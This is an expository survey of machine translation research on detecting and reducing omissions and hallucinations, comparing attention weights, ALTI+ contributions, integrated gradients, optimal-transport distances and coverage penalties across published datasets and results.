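To test the bottom of the importance ranking, He and colleagues had ten native speakers of Chinese mark any source words that a Transformer had omitted in 500 Chinese–English translations. At least two annotators checked each translation. The annotators found 553 omitted words in 178 of the sentences. The researchers then flagged the 5, 10 or 15 percent of source words with the lowest importance and compared them with the marked words.

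They report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged words that are omitted) with recall (the share of omitted words that the method flags).

| Method | Lowest 5% | Lowest 10% | Lowest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients are clearly the best of the three, though He and colleagues concede that "the accuracy is not high". The paper doesn't give sentence lengths, but at an average of 25 words, the 500 sentences would contain 12,500 words. If the scores cover all 500 sentences, using integrated gradients to flag 15 percent of the words finds about three quarters of the omissions, but nearly four out of five flags are false alarms. Random flagging would have an F1 of about 0.07, so attention does somewhat better than chance. If the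 scores cover only the 178 sentences with omissions, random flagging would reach about 0.14, and attention would do slightly worse than chance.

The comparison measured attention only as the highest weight a source word received at any step in the last decoder layer, so a single step with strong attention is enough to make a word look important. In the 2017 case studies, attention was highest on an omitted word in three of five errors, so this measure would probably have missed such words. Other layers, or sums instead of maximum values, might work better.

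The erasure method in this study masks one source word at a time and records the change in BLEU. It therefore needs a human translation, while integrated gradients don't. BLEU is also a noisy measure of one word's contribution, because masking a word can change the wording anywhere in the translation.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid because a complete translation doesn't need a counterpart for every source word. In He and colleagues' Chinese–English data, 17.6 percent of source words weren't linked to any target word, and these words received only 15.0 percent of the total importance. Some may be real omissions, but many are presumably grammatical words that English doesn't need. The importance scores for those grammatical words are accurate, but the low values make the words look like omissions.

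### Natural errors in 18 directions

He et al. tested omissions in one translation direction. *HalOmi*, the source of the error definitions used so far, covers 18. Ten are between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, which are high-resource pairs (with plenty of training data). Six are between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which are low-resource pairs (with little training data). The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair absent from the model's training data.

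Dale and colleagues translated ordinary text and Wikipedia discussion comments with the smallest version of NLLB-200, which has 600 million parameters. They didn't alter the model or the source sentences to provoke errors. For each language, one professional translator marked the errors and a second reviewed the marks, after both had passed a 15-item test. The resulting dataset has 144 to 197 sentence pairs per translation direction.

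NLLB makes few severe errors, so a random sample would have contained too few to study. Dale and colleagues instead chose most of the translations with the help of existing error detectors. For English–German, they drew 41 translations at random, 62 with a preference for suspicious ones, and 43 from among those with the worst detector scores. At least 17 percent of the translations in every direction have an omission, but because of how the sample was chosen, this figure does not estimate how often NLLB omits something.

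The selection could also affect the comparison between detectors. The translations that a detector rates worst include its false alarms as well as real errors, so selecting them could make the detector look less accurate than it is. The average source contribution from ALTI+ and the model's log-probability were both used for selection, but the new omission detector was not.

### Totals for each source token

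ALTI+ produces a table of contributions with a row for each target token and a column for each source token. The sum of a row is the source contribution for that target token. To find omissions, Dale and colleagues sum the columns instead, and call this variant ALTI-T (T for "transposed").

Suppose a model translates a three-token source sentence into two tokens. The source tokens contribute 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to the first target token and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 to the second. The contributions to each target token add up to 0.6, so the average source contribution looks normal. The contributions from each source token add up to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which makes the third source token the most likely omission.

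ALTI-T scores a whole translation by averaging the column totals, which gives 0.4 here. A low average means the translation made little use of many source tokens. One published score is 1.02, which confirms that the method sums contributions over the target tokens, since an average or maximum of shares couldn't exceed 1.

This has a consequence that Dale and colleagues don't discuss. The columns and the rows add up to the same grand total. ALTI-T divides this total by the number of source tokens, and the average source contribution divides it by the number of target tokens. Therefore

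ALTI-T = average source contribution × (target tokens / source tokens)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The sentence-level score is the ordinary source contribution multiplied by a length ratio, so it doesn't depend on which source tokens have low totals.

### Scores for whole sentences

Dale and colleagues tested omission detection only on translations without hallucinations. They used a version of AUC that also takes severity into account, so a detector loses points if it ranks a one-word omission above a missing clause. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, list the scores for each direction, with these averages:

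| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish–Yoruba | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-T | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Average source contribution | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average log-probability | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Attention-based detector | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

BLASER-QE is a separate model trained to rate translations. It does slightly better than ALTI-T in the high-resource directions but worse in the others, so ALTI-T has the best overall average in the table. ALTI-T's scores range from 0.59 for Spanish–English to 0.90 for English–Kashmiri. Each direction has fewer than 200 sentences, so some of this variation must be due to chance.

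The average source contribution detects omissions no better than guessing, as the previous section's example of a missing clause would suggest. But ALTI-T multiplies this average by the length ratio, so most of its ability to detect omissions probably comes from the ratio. Huang and colleagues observe that the omissions in *HalOmi* are often translations that ended too early, which a length ratio would catch.

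None of the nine detectors in Dale and colleagues' comparison uses the length ratio alone, which would be the obvious check. If the ratio alone scored about 0.77, the sentence-level result would provide almost no evidence about attribution.

The attention-based detector measures how far a translation's average attention weights are from those of good translations. It is near chance for hallucinations, at 0.53, but reaches about 0.70 for omissions. It probably does better on omissions because the second half of the source receives unusually little attention when a translation stops halfway. That pattern is easier to see in the weights than one missing "not", so the result doesn't contradict the weak correlations Tang and colleagues found for dropped negation.

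According to Dale and colleagues, most of NLLB's heads put about 75 percent of their attention weight on the end-of-sentence token, whose encoder vector is roughly a tenth the size of the others. The no-op explanation therefore probably applies to this model too. Leaving the token out slightly lowered the main attention-based score for omissions, from 0.71 to 0.69, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.65 for another version, which measures how unevenly attention is spread.

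None of these scores is high enough to rely on when omissions are rare. Suppose a detector's outputs for translations with and without omissions follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.77. A threshold that catches half of the omissions also flags about 15 percent of the translations without them. If 17 percent of translations have omissions, about four in ten flags are correct, but if only 2 percent do, about one in sixteen are.

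### One omission missed and one found

The Spanish translation of the English sentence about televisions leaves out "in a way", and ALTI-T gives it a score of 0.61. A correct Spanish translation of an English sentence about the comedian Larry Grayson scores lower, at 0.56, so any threshold that flags the omission would also flag the correct translation.

The omission was missed because the length ratio is close to one. The English has 12 words and the Spanish has 13, even with the omission, because "Most" becomes "La mayoría de los". Dale and colleagues also acknowledge that the result is still a possible translation, so it is reasonable for a detector not to rank it among the bad ones.

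The second source has two sentences. The first is about a man who became a celebrity because his tomb was discovered in 1922. The model left out the entire second sentence, "While many tombs of the past were robbed, this tomb was left virtually undisturbed." The translation's ALTI-T score is 0.29, which is a clear sign of the omission.

Here the average source contribution is 0.56, higher than the 0.52 for the sentence about televisions. The Spanish has 14 words and the English has 26. Multiplying 0.56 by 14/26 gives 0.30, almost exactly the published score, although the method counts tokens, not words. Comparing the lengths of the two texts would have revealed the same problem.

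The average log-probability per token did not help detect the omission. It was −0.66 for the translation with the missing sentence and −0.74 for the correct one about Larry Grayson, so the model was more confident in the words of the incomplete translation.

### Which words are missing

Identifying the omitted words is a better test of attribution, because a single length ratio for the whole sentence can't show which words are missing. Dale and colleagues compared the column totals with the log-probability of each source word given the translation, which they computed by running NLLB in the opposite direction. A word that the translation omits should be hard to predict from it.

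Huang and colleagues report these word-level AUCs for omissions, along with those of their own aligner:

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ contributions | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Reverse log-probability | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| OTTAWA word aligner | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

By these rounded figures, source contributions are two points ahead of log-probability in the high-resource directions and two points behind in the low-resource ones. It would be fairer to call the two methods equally good than to conclude, as Dale and colleagues do, that contributions are better.

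Log-probability and source contributions produce different errors, though. Log-probability tends to be low at the beginning of a word or sentence, where many continuations are possible. Contributions tend to be low at the end of a word, where the preceding pieces already determine what comes next. A word's score is the worst score among its pieces, so both patterns can produce false alarms. Dale and colleagues trained a simple classifier to combine the two scores. On sentences it hadn't seen, it did noticeably better than either score alone.

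Translation length may still affect the word-level results. If the AUC pools words from many sentences, every source word whose sentence received a shortened translation looks more likely to have been omitted, because it had fewer target tokens to contribute to. Ranking the words within each sentence would remove this effect and show how well the method distinguishes "in a way" from the rest of its sentence.

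### Why induced errors mislead

Before *HalOmi*, researchers often provoked errors because natural ones are rare. Dale and colleagues tested whether provoked errors are a safe substitute for natural ones. They multiplied the cross-attention output in every decoder layer by 0.3, which weakens the source's influence, and had the resulting translations annotated in the same way.

| Detector and error | Natural | Induced |
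|---|---|---|
| ALTI-T, omissions | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| XNLI, omissions | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Average source contribution, hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Average log-probability, hallucinations | 0.79 | 0.72 |

XNLI, a separate model that judges whether each of two texts implies the other, detects induced omissions better than ALTI-T but does worse on natural ones. For hallucinations, the ranking of the two detectors in the table also reverses between induced and natural errors. In both cases, a researcher who tested only on induced errors would have chosen the method that does worse on natural ones.

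The changes remained when Dale and colleagues matched the two sets for error type, text source and translation direction. With the sets matched, ALTI-T fell from 0.76 to 0.61, so a different mix of errors can't be the main explanation.

A more likely explanation is that weakening cross-attention directly changes the quantity that ALTI+ measures. In the earlier example, a prefix vector of (3, 1) and a source vector of (1, 1) gave the source a contribution of 0.33. Multiplying the source vector by 0.3 lowers this to 0.13, whether or not the translation is wrong. Hallucinations produced this way come from a weak source, so they unfairly favor a detector that measures the source's strength.

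To induce omissions, the same change weakens all source words at every step. But a model that stops translating after the first of two sentences may have processed both normally, so its omissions don't necessarily resemble the induced ones.

### Detectors that compare the two texts

Some newer detectors compare the source with the finished translation, without using the translation model. OTTAWA, by Huang and colleagues, represents each word by a vector from LaBSE, a multilingual model trained on translations, and matches words with similar vectors. Ordinary aligners assume that most words have a partner, which is false when the translation is bad. OTTAWA therefore adds an artificial "null" word at a typical distance from all the others. A source word can be matched to the null word if no word in the translation is closer, and many such matches indicate an omission.

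In detecting omissions at the sentence level, OTTAWA has an average AUC of 0.79 and ALTI-T 0.77. A standard aligner with the same vectors also reaches 0.79, so the null word adds little here, though it helps greatly with hallucinations. At the word level, OTTAWA is well behind ALTI+ (0.71 against 0.78). Access to the model's internals therefore seems most useful for finding exactly which words were omitted.

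Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, extend the comparison to whole documents. Their score for a source word is one minus its highest similarity to any word in the translation. Omissions are harder to detect in long texts because a name missing from one paragraph of the translation may appear in another. Their method first finds roughly matching regions of the two documents, then compares words only within those regions.

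They tested it on translations from a 2024 competition, in which professional translators had marked the errors. Restricting the search raised the AUC for omitted tokens from 0.831 to 0.867 for English–German and from 0.733 to 0.788 for Japanese–Chinese. The test data differ from those in *HalOmi*, so these figures don't show whether the method is better than ALTI+. But it works on the output of any system, including commercial models whose weights are secret.

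Some of these systems still omit text. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and found that omission or truncation was the most common kind of major error. Grok 4.3 had 48 such errors, while GPT-5.5 had nine major errors of any kind.

Partial omissions are still hard to detect. *M2PO* (2025) compares two automatic quality metrics and a model's log-probability with how much of the source each *HalOmi* translation covers. It calls coverage between 30 and 80, where partial errors are common, a "Zone of Uncertainty".

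### A low total can be a result of the omission

Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't explain why a word is missing. Suppose a complete German translation has ten tokens, and the source word "not" contributes 0.4 to "nicht" and 0.05 to each of the other nine, for a total of 0.85. If the model leaves out "nicht" and everything else stays the same, the total falls to 0.45. Here the omission causes the low total, because it removes the token to which "not" would have contributed most.

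The total would be low whether the encoder lost the negation or the decoder had the information but scored another token higher. The same is true of integrated gradients, which also sum contributions only over the tokens the model generated.

Strengthening the word's contribution at the step where it belonged could help distinguish between these explanations, as suggested for dropped negation. Neither He and colleagues nor Dale and colleagues tried this.

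The best clue to why the model omitted the sentence about the robbed tombs is the input itself. Dale and colleagues note that many severe errors occur on unusual inputs, such as several sentences joined together, fragments and text with typos. They suggest adding more such examples to the training data, but did not test this. A quicker check would be to give the model the second sentence by itself. If the model translates it correctly, the problem is in handling two sentences at once, not in any of the words that ALTI+ would flag.

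## Detecting translations that ignore the source

Attention detects hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to the source, better than it detects other errors. A model that hallucinates goes wrong at nearly every step, so a detector can combine evidence from the whole sentence. If the model only drops a single "not", the attention for the rest of the sentence can look normal.

### A collection of natural hallucinations

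Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, which Guerreiro, Voita and Martins built for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022). They trained a German–English Transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. Hallucinations are rare under such clean conditions, so they ran about ten detectors over the translations and mostly picked those that at least one detector ranked among the worst. Professional translators then judged 3,415 of them.

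The translators found 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with ordinary errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 are fully detached, so nothing in them comes from the source. Another 90 are strongly detached but keep some connection to it. In one of these, a complaint about the price of bus and metro tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about the location of a Stockholm hotel. The other 86 are oscillatory and repeat phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia".

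The fully detached group contains only 44 different sentences, so it is less varied than its size suggests. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) reports that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears 104 times among 380 hallucinations from the dataset. (Some may be duplicates, since 380 is the sum of the counts for the three types, and a translation can have two labels.) Vasileva and Sim thought the data looked synthetic, but the model did produce this sentence, for sources as different as a description of a hotel view and a remark about mobile phones. A detector that recognises this one failure will therefore do well on the whole group.

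### Counting neglected source words

Guerreiro and colleagues tested two simple attention heuristics, both of which average attention over the heads of the last decoder layer. One measures how much attention goes to the end-of-sentence token. Almost all the translations it flagged were correct, as one would expect if attending to this token often has no effect.

The other heuristic adds up the attention each source word receives over the whole translation and counts the words whose total is below 0.2. This count found hallucinations better than every other heuristic except the average log-probability of the translation's tokens. Log-probability also caught nearly all the hallucinations that the count found, so the researchers recommend using log-probability instead.

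The count was, however, "by far the best" of the methods at detecting translations that leave out part of the source. In these cases, the attention typically follows a diagonal as the decoder works through the beginning of the source in order. The decoder then stops, so the remaining words receive almost no attention.

Some of this success must come from length alone. The attention weights for each target token sum to 1, so a translation of four tokens distributes a total weight of 4 over the source. If the source has 30 tokens, each receives 0.13 on average, and most will fall below the threshold regardless of where the decoder attends. The researchers did not compare the count with a simple length ratio.

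### Distance from a normal pattern

A fixed threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with the Wasserstein distance. The method averages the attention over all target tokens, which gives one share for each source position, and compares these shares with a reference pattern. The distance is the least movement of weight between positions needed to turn one pattern into the other. A large distance is a sign of a hallucination.

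The simplest reference is a uniform pattern, with equal weight on each of the n source positions. For this comparison, every move costs the same however far the weight travels, so the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

W(π, u) = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

Suppose a source has four positions and a good translation gives them shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Each differs from 0.25 by 0.05, so the distance, which is half the sum of the differences, is 0.1. If a hallucination gives them 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.9 instead, the differences are 0.23, 0.22, 0.2 and 0.65, and the distance is 0.65.

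But the model doesn't attend evenly to the source in good translations either, so the researchers also compared each translation's attention pattern with typical ones. They collected patterns from 250,000 good translations by the same model. For each new translation, they took up to 1,000 of these patterns from translations of similar length, computed the distance to each, and averaged the four smallest distances.

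This comparison multiplies the weight moved by the number of positions it travels. Suppose the typical pattern is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, with extra weight on the final token. A translation with the reverse pattern, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, is just as far from uniform (0.15). But matching the typical pattern requires moving a weight of 0.2 across three positions, so the distance between the two patterns is 0.6.

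The combined detector uses the distance to uniform if it is extremely high and the distance to typical patterns otherwise. These are the AUCs on the German–English dataset:

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of neglected words | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Distance to uniform | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance to typical patterns | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
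| Combined distance | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| LaBSE similarity | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The combined distance is the best of the methods that use only the translation model. Its advantage over log-probability comes from detecting oscillatory hallucinations, and length contributes here too. A translation that repeats itself is often too long for its source, so the method compares it with translations of longer sentences. Choosing reference patterns without regard to length lowered the AUC of the distance to typical patterns from 0.84 to 0.81.

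Even the combined detector is unreliable. A threshold that catches 90 percent of all hallucinations also flags 48 percent of the other translations. For fully detached hallucinations alone, the false alarm rate is only 4 percent. LaBSE, which compares the meanings of the source and the translation without access to the translation model, does better overall.

The results also come from one model and one translation direction, so they may not carry over to other languages. When Dale and colleagues later compared detectors across the 18 directions of *HalOmi*, conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold.

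### The signal in each decoder layer

The 2023 detector uses only the last decoder layer. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, computed scores for all six layers on 3,414 translations from the same dataset. They also introduced a measure of how often the decoder returns to the same source position. They note which position receives the most attention at each step and calculate the entropy of these positions over the translation. If the same position receives the most attention at every step, the entropy is zero. If four positions each receive the most attention in a quarter of the steps, it is ln 4, or about 1.39.

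| Measure | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to uniform, best layer | 0.946 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| Distance to uniform, last layer | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Return to one position, all layers | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| Distance to typical patterns, all layers | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |

For fully detached hallucinations, the entropy is close to zero in every layer, so the decoder attends most to the same position throughout. For correct translations, it reaches 1.77 in the third layer, which is about what it would be if six positions each received the most attention equally often. The AUC of 0.957 may be partly due to the dataset, because many of these hallucinations are the same sentence about friendly staff.

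Onyshchuk and colleagues compare average attention in the hallucinations with that in 2,882 "confirmed-correct" translations, but the translators judged only 2,048 to be correct. The comparison group must therefore contain hundreds of translations with ordinary errors.

### Which scores are suspicious?

In Onyshchuk and colleagues' data, attention was more concentrated when the model hallucinated. The average distance to uniform, which they describe as a measure of concentration, was 0.296 for hallucinations and 0.249 for the comparison group. This agrees with their own discussion and with the 2023 detector, which flags translations with a large distance, but it contradicts their statement that low values flag possible hallucinations.

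The AUCs make sense only if high values count as suspicious, so the description is probably a mistake. Attention that stays on one position is far from uniform, so a detector implemented as described, flagging low values, would rank the fully detached hallucinations as the safest translations. Its AUC in the best layer would be about 0.05 instead of 0.946.

A difference in the formula is a more likely explanation for the last layer's values below 0.5 than the one Onyshchuk and colleagues give. They attribute the values to the layer's role, since its attention is highly concentrated whether or not the translation is good. But the 2023 detector used the same layer and reached 0.96 for fully detached, 0.72 for strongly detached and 0.70 for oscillatory hallucinations.

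The 2023 detector averages the attention over all steps before measuring its distance from uniform, whereas the 2026 study measures the distance at each step and then averages the results. Suppose a decoder translates four source words in order, with all its attention on one word at a time. Its attention averaged over the four steps is uniform, so the 2023 distance is zero, even though the attention at each step is as concentrated as possible.

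The formula in the 2026 study also gives a higher score when attention weight has to move farther. Spreading a weight of 1 evenly over four positions scores 1.5 from either end and 1 from either middle position, so a decoder that works through the sentence averages 1.25. A decoder stuck on the last position scores only slightly higher, at 1.5, and one stuck on the second position scores 1, so it looks safer than the correct decoder. When attention is sharp, as it is in the last layer, the formula can barely distinguish a decoder that moves through the source from one that is stuck.

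Measuring how far attention moves avoids this problem. Onyshchuk and colleagues computed the shift in attention between consecutive steps, which averaged 0.082 for hallucinations and 0.124 for the comparison group. In correct translations, attention moved most in roughly the first quarter of the output. Hallucinations lacked this early phase, so the researchers suggest that a detector could flag them before the translation is complete, but they did not test one.

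### How much the source contributes

Attention can show that the decoder is stuck, but not how much it relies on the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses ALTI+ to measure the source contribution on the German–English dataset, averaged over each translation. To compare detectors, it sets each detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of the hallucinations and measures precision in percent.

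| Detector | Precision, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| ALTI+ source contribution | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| LaBSE similarity | 70.3 | 25.9 |

ALTI+ is more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached hallucinations, and almost as precise as LaBSE, but it loses its advantage over log-probability when all hallucinations are counted together. Of the 3,415 translations in the dataset, 323 are labelled as hallucinations, so flagging at random would be 9.5 percent precise. To catch 90 percent of the hallucinations, ALTI+ has to flag about two thirds of the dataset.

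The strongly detached hallucinations fall into two clusters. Some have source contributions as low as those of fully detached hallucinations, while others have source contributions similar to those of ordinary errors, which are distributed much like those of correct translations.

### Contributions that stay the same

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about the source contribution. They applied Voita and colleagues' version of relevance propagation to an English–Chinese Transformer. To provoke hallucinations, they misspelled or capitalised words in the source, or inserted a random token at the start. They compared 2,200 hallucinations with the model's translations of the unaltered sentences.

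The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations, by about 0.1. This contradicts the idea that a hallucinating model relies too little on the source, at least for these cases. The result may not conflict with the finding of Dale and colleagues, who studied natural hallucinations in a different language pair and used a different attribution method.

The clearer sign was that the contributions hardly changed from one step to the next. Suppose three source words contribute 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 to every token of a translation. The total of 0.6 looks normal at each step, but a translation should draw on different source words as it proceeds. To measure this, Xu and colleagues average the contributions over short stretches of the output and compute the cosine similarity between neighbouring stretches. The similarity is 1 if the pattern stays the same.

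They trained a small classifier on about 1,000 provoked examples, using this similarity and the contributions of the first and last few source words. They then tested it on natural translations that bilingual annotators had labelled, including 189 German–English and 111 English–Chinese hallucinations. These are the AUCs:

| Classifier | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.97 |
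| Relevance propagation, without the similarity between stretches | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Attention weights, same features | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Relevance propagation does far better than attention weights with the same features, which is some of the best evidence that tracing contributions through the model adds information that attention lacks. In the provoked hallucinations that got stuck in repetition, attention changed less between steps than in normal translations, but in the more fluent ones it changed more. It is therefore doubtful that the 0.957 for returning to one position would hold for a more varied set of hallucinations.

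Hallucinations made up 45 percent of the German–English test set, far more than in ordinary use. For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues had the model translate 10,000 English news sentences and checked the 20 translations their detector rated most suspicious. Only 45 percent of these were hallucinations. They then set their detector and LASER, a model that compares sentence meanings, to flag one percent of the sentences each. The two agreed on only nine translations, eight of which (89 percent) were hallucinations.

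### The right words, wrongly rendered

These detectors are meant to catch cases where the decoder has stopped using the source. A decoder can also attend to the right source words and still mistranslate them. Onyshchuk and colleagues call these two errors "retrieval failure" and "content misuse", and argue that attention can reveal only the first.

In one French translation, a doctor's status as a health care worker became his state of health. Attention to "status" and "health" would look normal, because they are the right source words for the French phrase. The source contribution could also be normal, because the model did build the phrase from the source but combined the words incorrectly.

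Attention weights can't show this kind of fault at the step where it happens, because the model computes them before it turns the information into a word.

To see how far the problem extends, Onyshchuk and colleagues applied the distance to uniform to summaries, which often distort facts that the model has correctly located. On news summaries labelled as faithful or unfaithful, its average accuracy was 57.4 percent, compared with 50 for guessing and 72.1 for a model trained for the task. The 57.4 overstates the accuracy, because they chose the threshold on the same summaries. The comparison fits their argument, but they did not check whether the model attended to the right words in the unfaithful summaries.

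Some strongly detached translations may be hard to detect for the same reason. In the sentence about Stockholm tickets, the model may have attended normally to "Stockholm" and then made up the hotel. In an extreme case, a model copies the German source instead of translating it. Guerreiro and colleagues found that their detector misses such copies because the attention moves along the sentence as it would in a good translation. Comparing the output with the source catches this error immediately.

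The relevance-based classifier has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues found that it can miss a translation that garbles a long stretch of rare words if the model is still using the source. It can also mistake incomplete translations for hallucinations.

Small additions are also hard to detect because they barely change the average source contribution. Suppose a translation has 20 tokens with a source contribution of 0.6 each. If two of them instead have no basis in the source and their contribution falls to 0.1, the average only drops to 0.55, well within the normal range.

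Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, report that language models often make additions of this kind. One model added the name of North Korea when translating a sentence about "its" nuclear programme into Dutch. Attention weights are not available when they check translations, so they use a word aligner and flag any two neighbouring target words that are not aligned to any source word. On 197 English–Italian translations containing 22 small additions, the method found 77 percent of the additions, but only 22 percent of its flags were correct. Some of the false alarms were helpful expansions, such as writing out "NSW" as "New South Wales".

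Another approach is to train a separate model to read both the source and the translation. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, did this for translations from Sinhala into English and reached an AUC of 0.970. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled or removed the source sentences, so the detector does compare the two texts. However, they created the errors artificially, for example by swapping names or changing numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier detector trained on artificial errors was one of the worst at finding natural hallucinations. The Sinhala detector also would not help with omissions, because its training labels mark only words that are present in the translation.

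## Reducing omissions by changing attention or decoding

Detectors flag omissions without restoring the missing words. If a model drops a word because the decoder gives it too little attention, giving it more should prevent the omission. Since 2016, researchers have tried this by changing either the attention or how the decoder chooses between candidate translations.

### Keeping a record of past attention

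Phrase-based systems kept a list of the source words they had translated and stopped only when the list was complete. A neural model has no such list and stops whenever it picks the end-of-sentence token. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, added a softer version of the list to a recurrent model. For each source word j, it records the attention the word has received up to step t (its coverage):

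Cₜⱼ = (α₁ⱼ + α₂ⱼ + … + αₜⱼ) / Φⱼ

Φⱼ is the model's estimate of how many target words the source word will produce. If that number is 2 and the word's weights so far add up to 1.2, its coverage is 0.6. The small network that scores source positions takes the coverage as an extra input, so it can learn to give lower scores to words whose coverage is already high. Since the weights at each step sum to one, the other words then get more weight.

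In the version that worked best, a vector of ten numbers replaces the sum, and a small recurrent network updates the vector at every step. This raised Chinese–English quality from 28.3 to 30.1 BLEU. Two evaluators checked 200 sentences without knowing which system had produced each translation. The share of source words left untranslated fell from 25.0 to 16.7 percent, and the share translated more than once fell from 4.5 to 2.7 percent.

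A second evaluation found a much smaller effect. In *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), four evaluators judged 100 sentences and found that coverage lowered the share of untranslated words from 8.8 to 7.7 percent. If the sentences averaged 25 words, the difference is fewer than 30 words, so a few missing clauses could account for it. The paper's own method, which uses separate network layers to track translated and untranslated content, cut under-translation by 35.2 percent.

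Restored content can also be wrong. In one Chinese sentence from the 2016 study, the final clause means that Jordan's team won four games and lost eight while he recovered from surgery. The original model omitted this clause. The coverage model wrote "with a team in the period of 4 to 8", which the paper counts as a corrected omission, although the winning and losing are still missing.

Tu and colleagues warn against reading total attention as how much of a word the model has translated, because each encoder vector also carries information from the rest of the sentence. They tried adding a training penalty that pushed each word's total attention towards its expected number of target words. Word alignment improved slightly, but the translations consistently got worse. If too little attention were the main problem, one would expect this penalty to help.

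### Penalising neglected words

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) leaves the attention alone and changes how the decoder ranks candidate translations. It divides a candidate's log-probability by a measure of its length (length normalisation) and adds a coverage penalty:

penalty = β · Σᵢ log(min(total attention to source word i, 1))

The parameter β controls the strength of the penalty, and Google set it to 0.2. A source word with a total attention of 1 or more adds no penalty, since totals are capped at 1 and log 1 is zero. A word with a total of 0.5 adds 0.7β, and one with a total of 0.1 adds 2.3β.

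On an English–French development set, the penalty alone raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. Length normalisation alone, which does not use attention, achieved most of that gain, reaching 31.2. Combining the two gave no more than 31.4.

This overlap arises because the penalty partly measures length, as does the count of neglected words used to detect hallucinations. If a five-token translation of a ten-word source spreads its attention evenly, each source word receives a total attention of 0.5 and the penalty is 6.9β. A ten-token translation of the same source with evenly spread attention has no penalty, regardless of which tokens it contains.

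Other groups had less success. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) found no gain from a coverage penalty beyond that of a sufficiently large length penalty. *The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System* (2017) searched over settings for length and coverage penalties and found none that raised BLEU.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Coverage-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, argue that Google's penalty comes too late, since it only ranks the few candidates that survive beam search. They apply a coverage score at every step instead. Early in a translation most source words have had almost no attention, and the logarithm would punish every candidate severely, so they treat any total below a fixed minimum as equal to that minimum. These are BLEU scores for a recurrent Chinese–English model, where the beam size is the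 number of partial translations the search keeps:

| Scoring method | Beam size 10 | Beam size 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability only | 30.9 | 18.0 |
| Length normalisation | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Google's coverage penalty | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Length normalisation and penalty | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| Coverage score at every step | 32.2 | 32.8 |

At the usual beam size of around 10, the coverage score does no better than length normalisation. Its advantage appears with a very large beam, where translations scored by log-probability alone are only 0.61 times as long as the human ones. The coverage score raises this ratio to 0.94. The researchers measured only BLEU and length, so their results don't show how many omitted words the coverage score restored.

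### Coverage in Transformers

These methods assume one set of attention weights per target token. The original Transformer has 48 sets, so a coverage method must choose among them or average them. Attention to the end-of-sentence token also distorts the totals. In NLLB-200, Mutisya and Mugane found that content tokens received at most a fifth of the cross-attention. Suppose a 20-token source has a complete translation of 20 tokens, and the source's content tokens receive a fifth of the weight. Their total is 4, or 0.2 each if they share it equally, so Google's formula would give this complete translation a penalty of about 32β.

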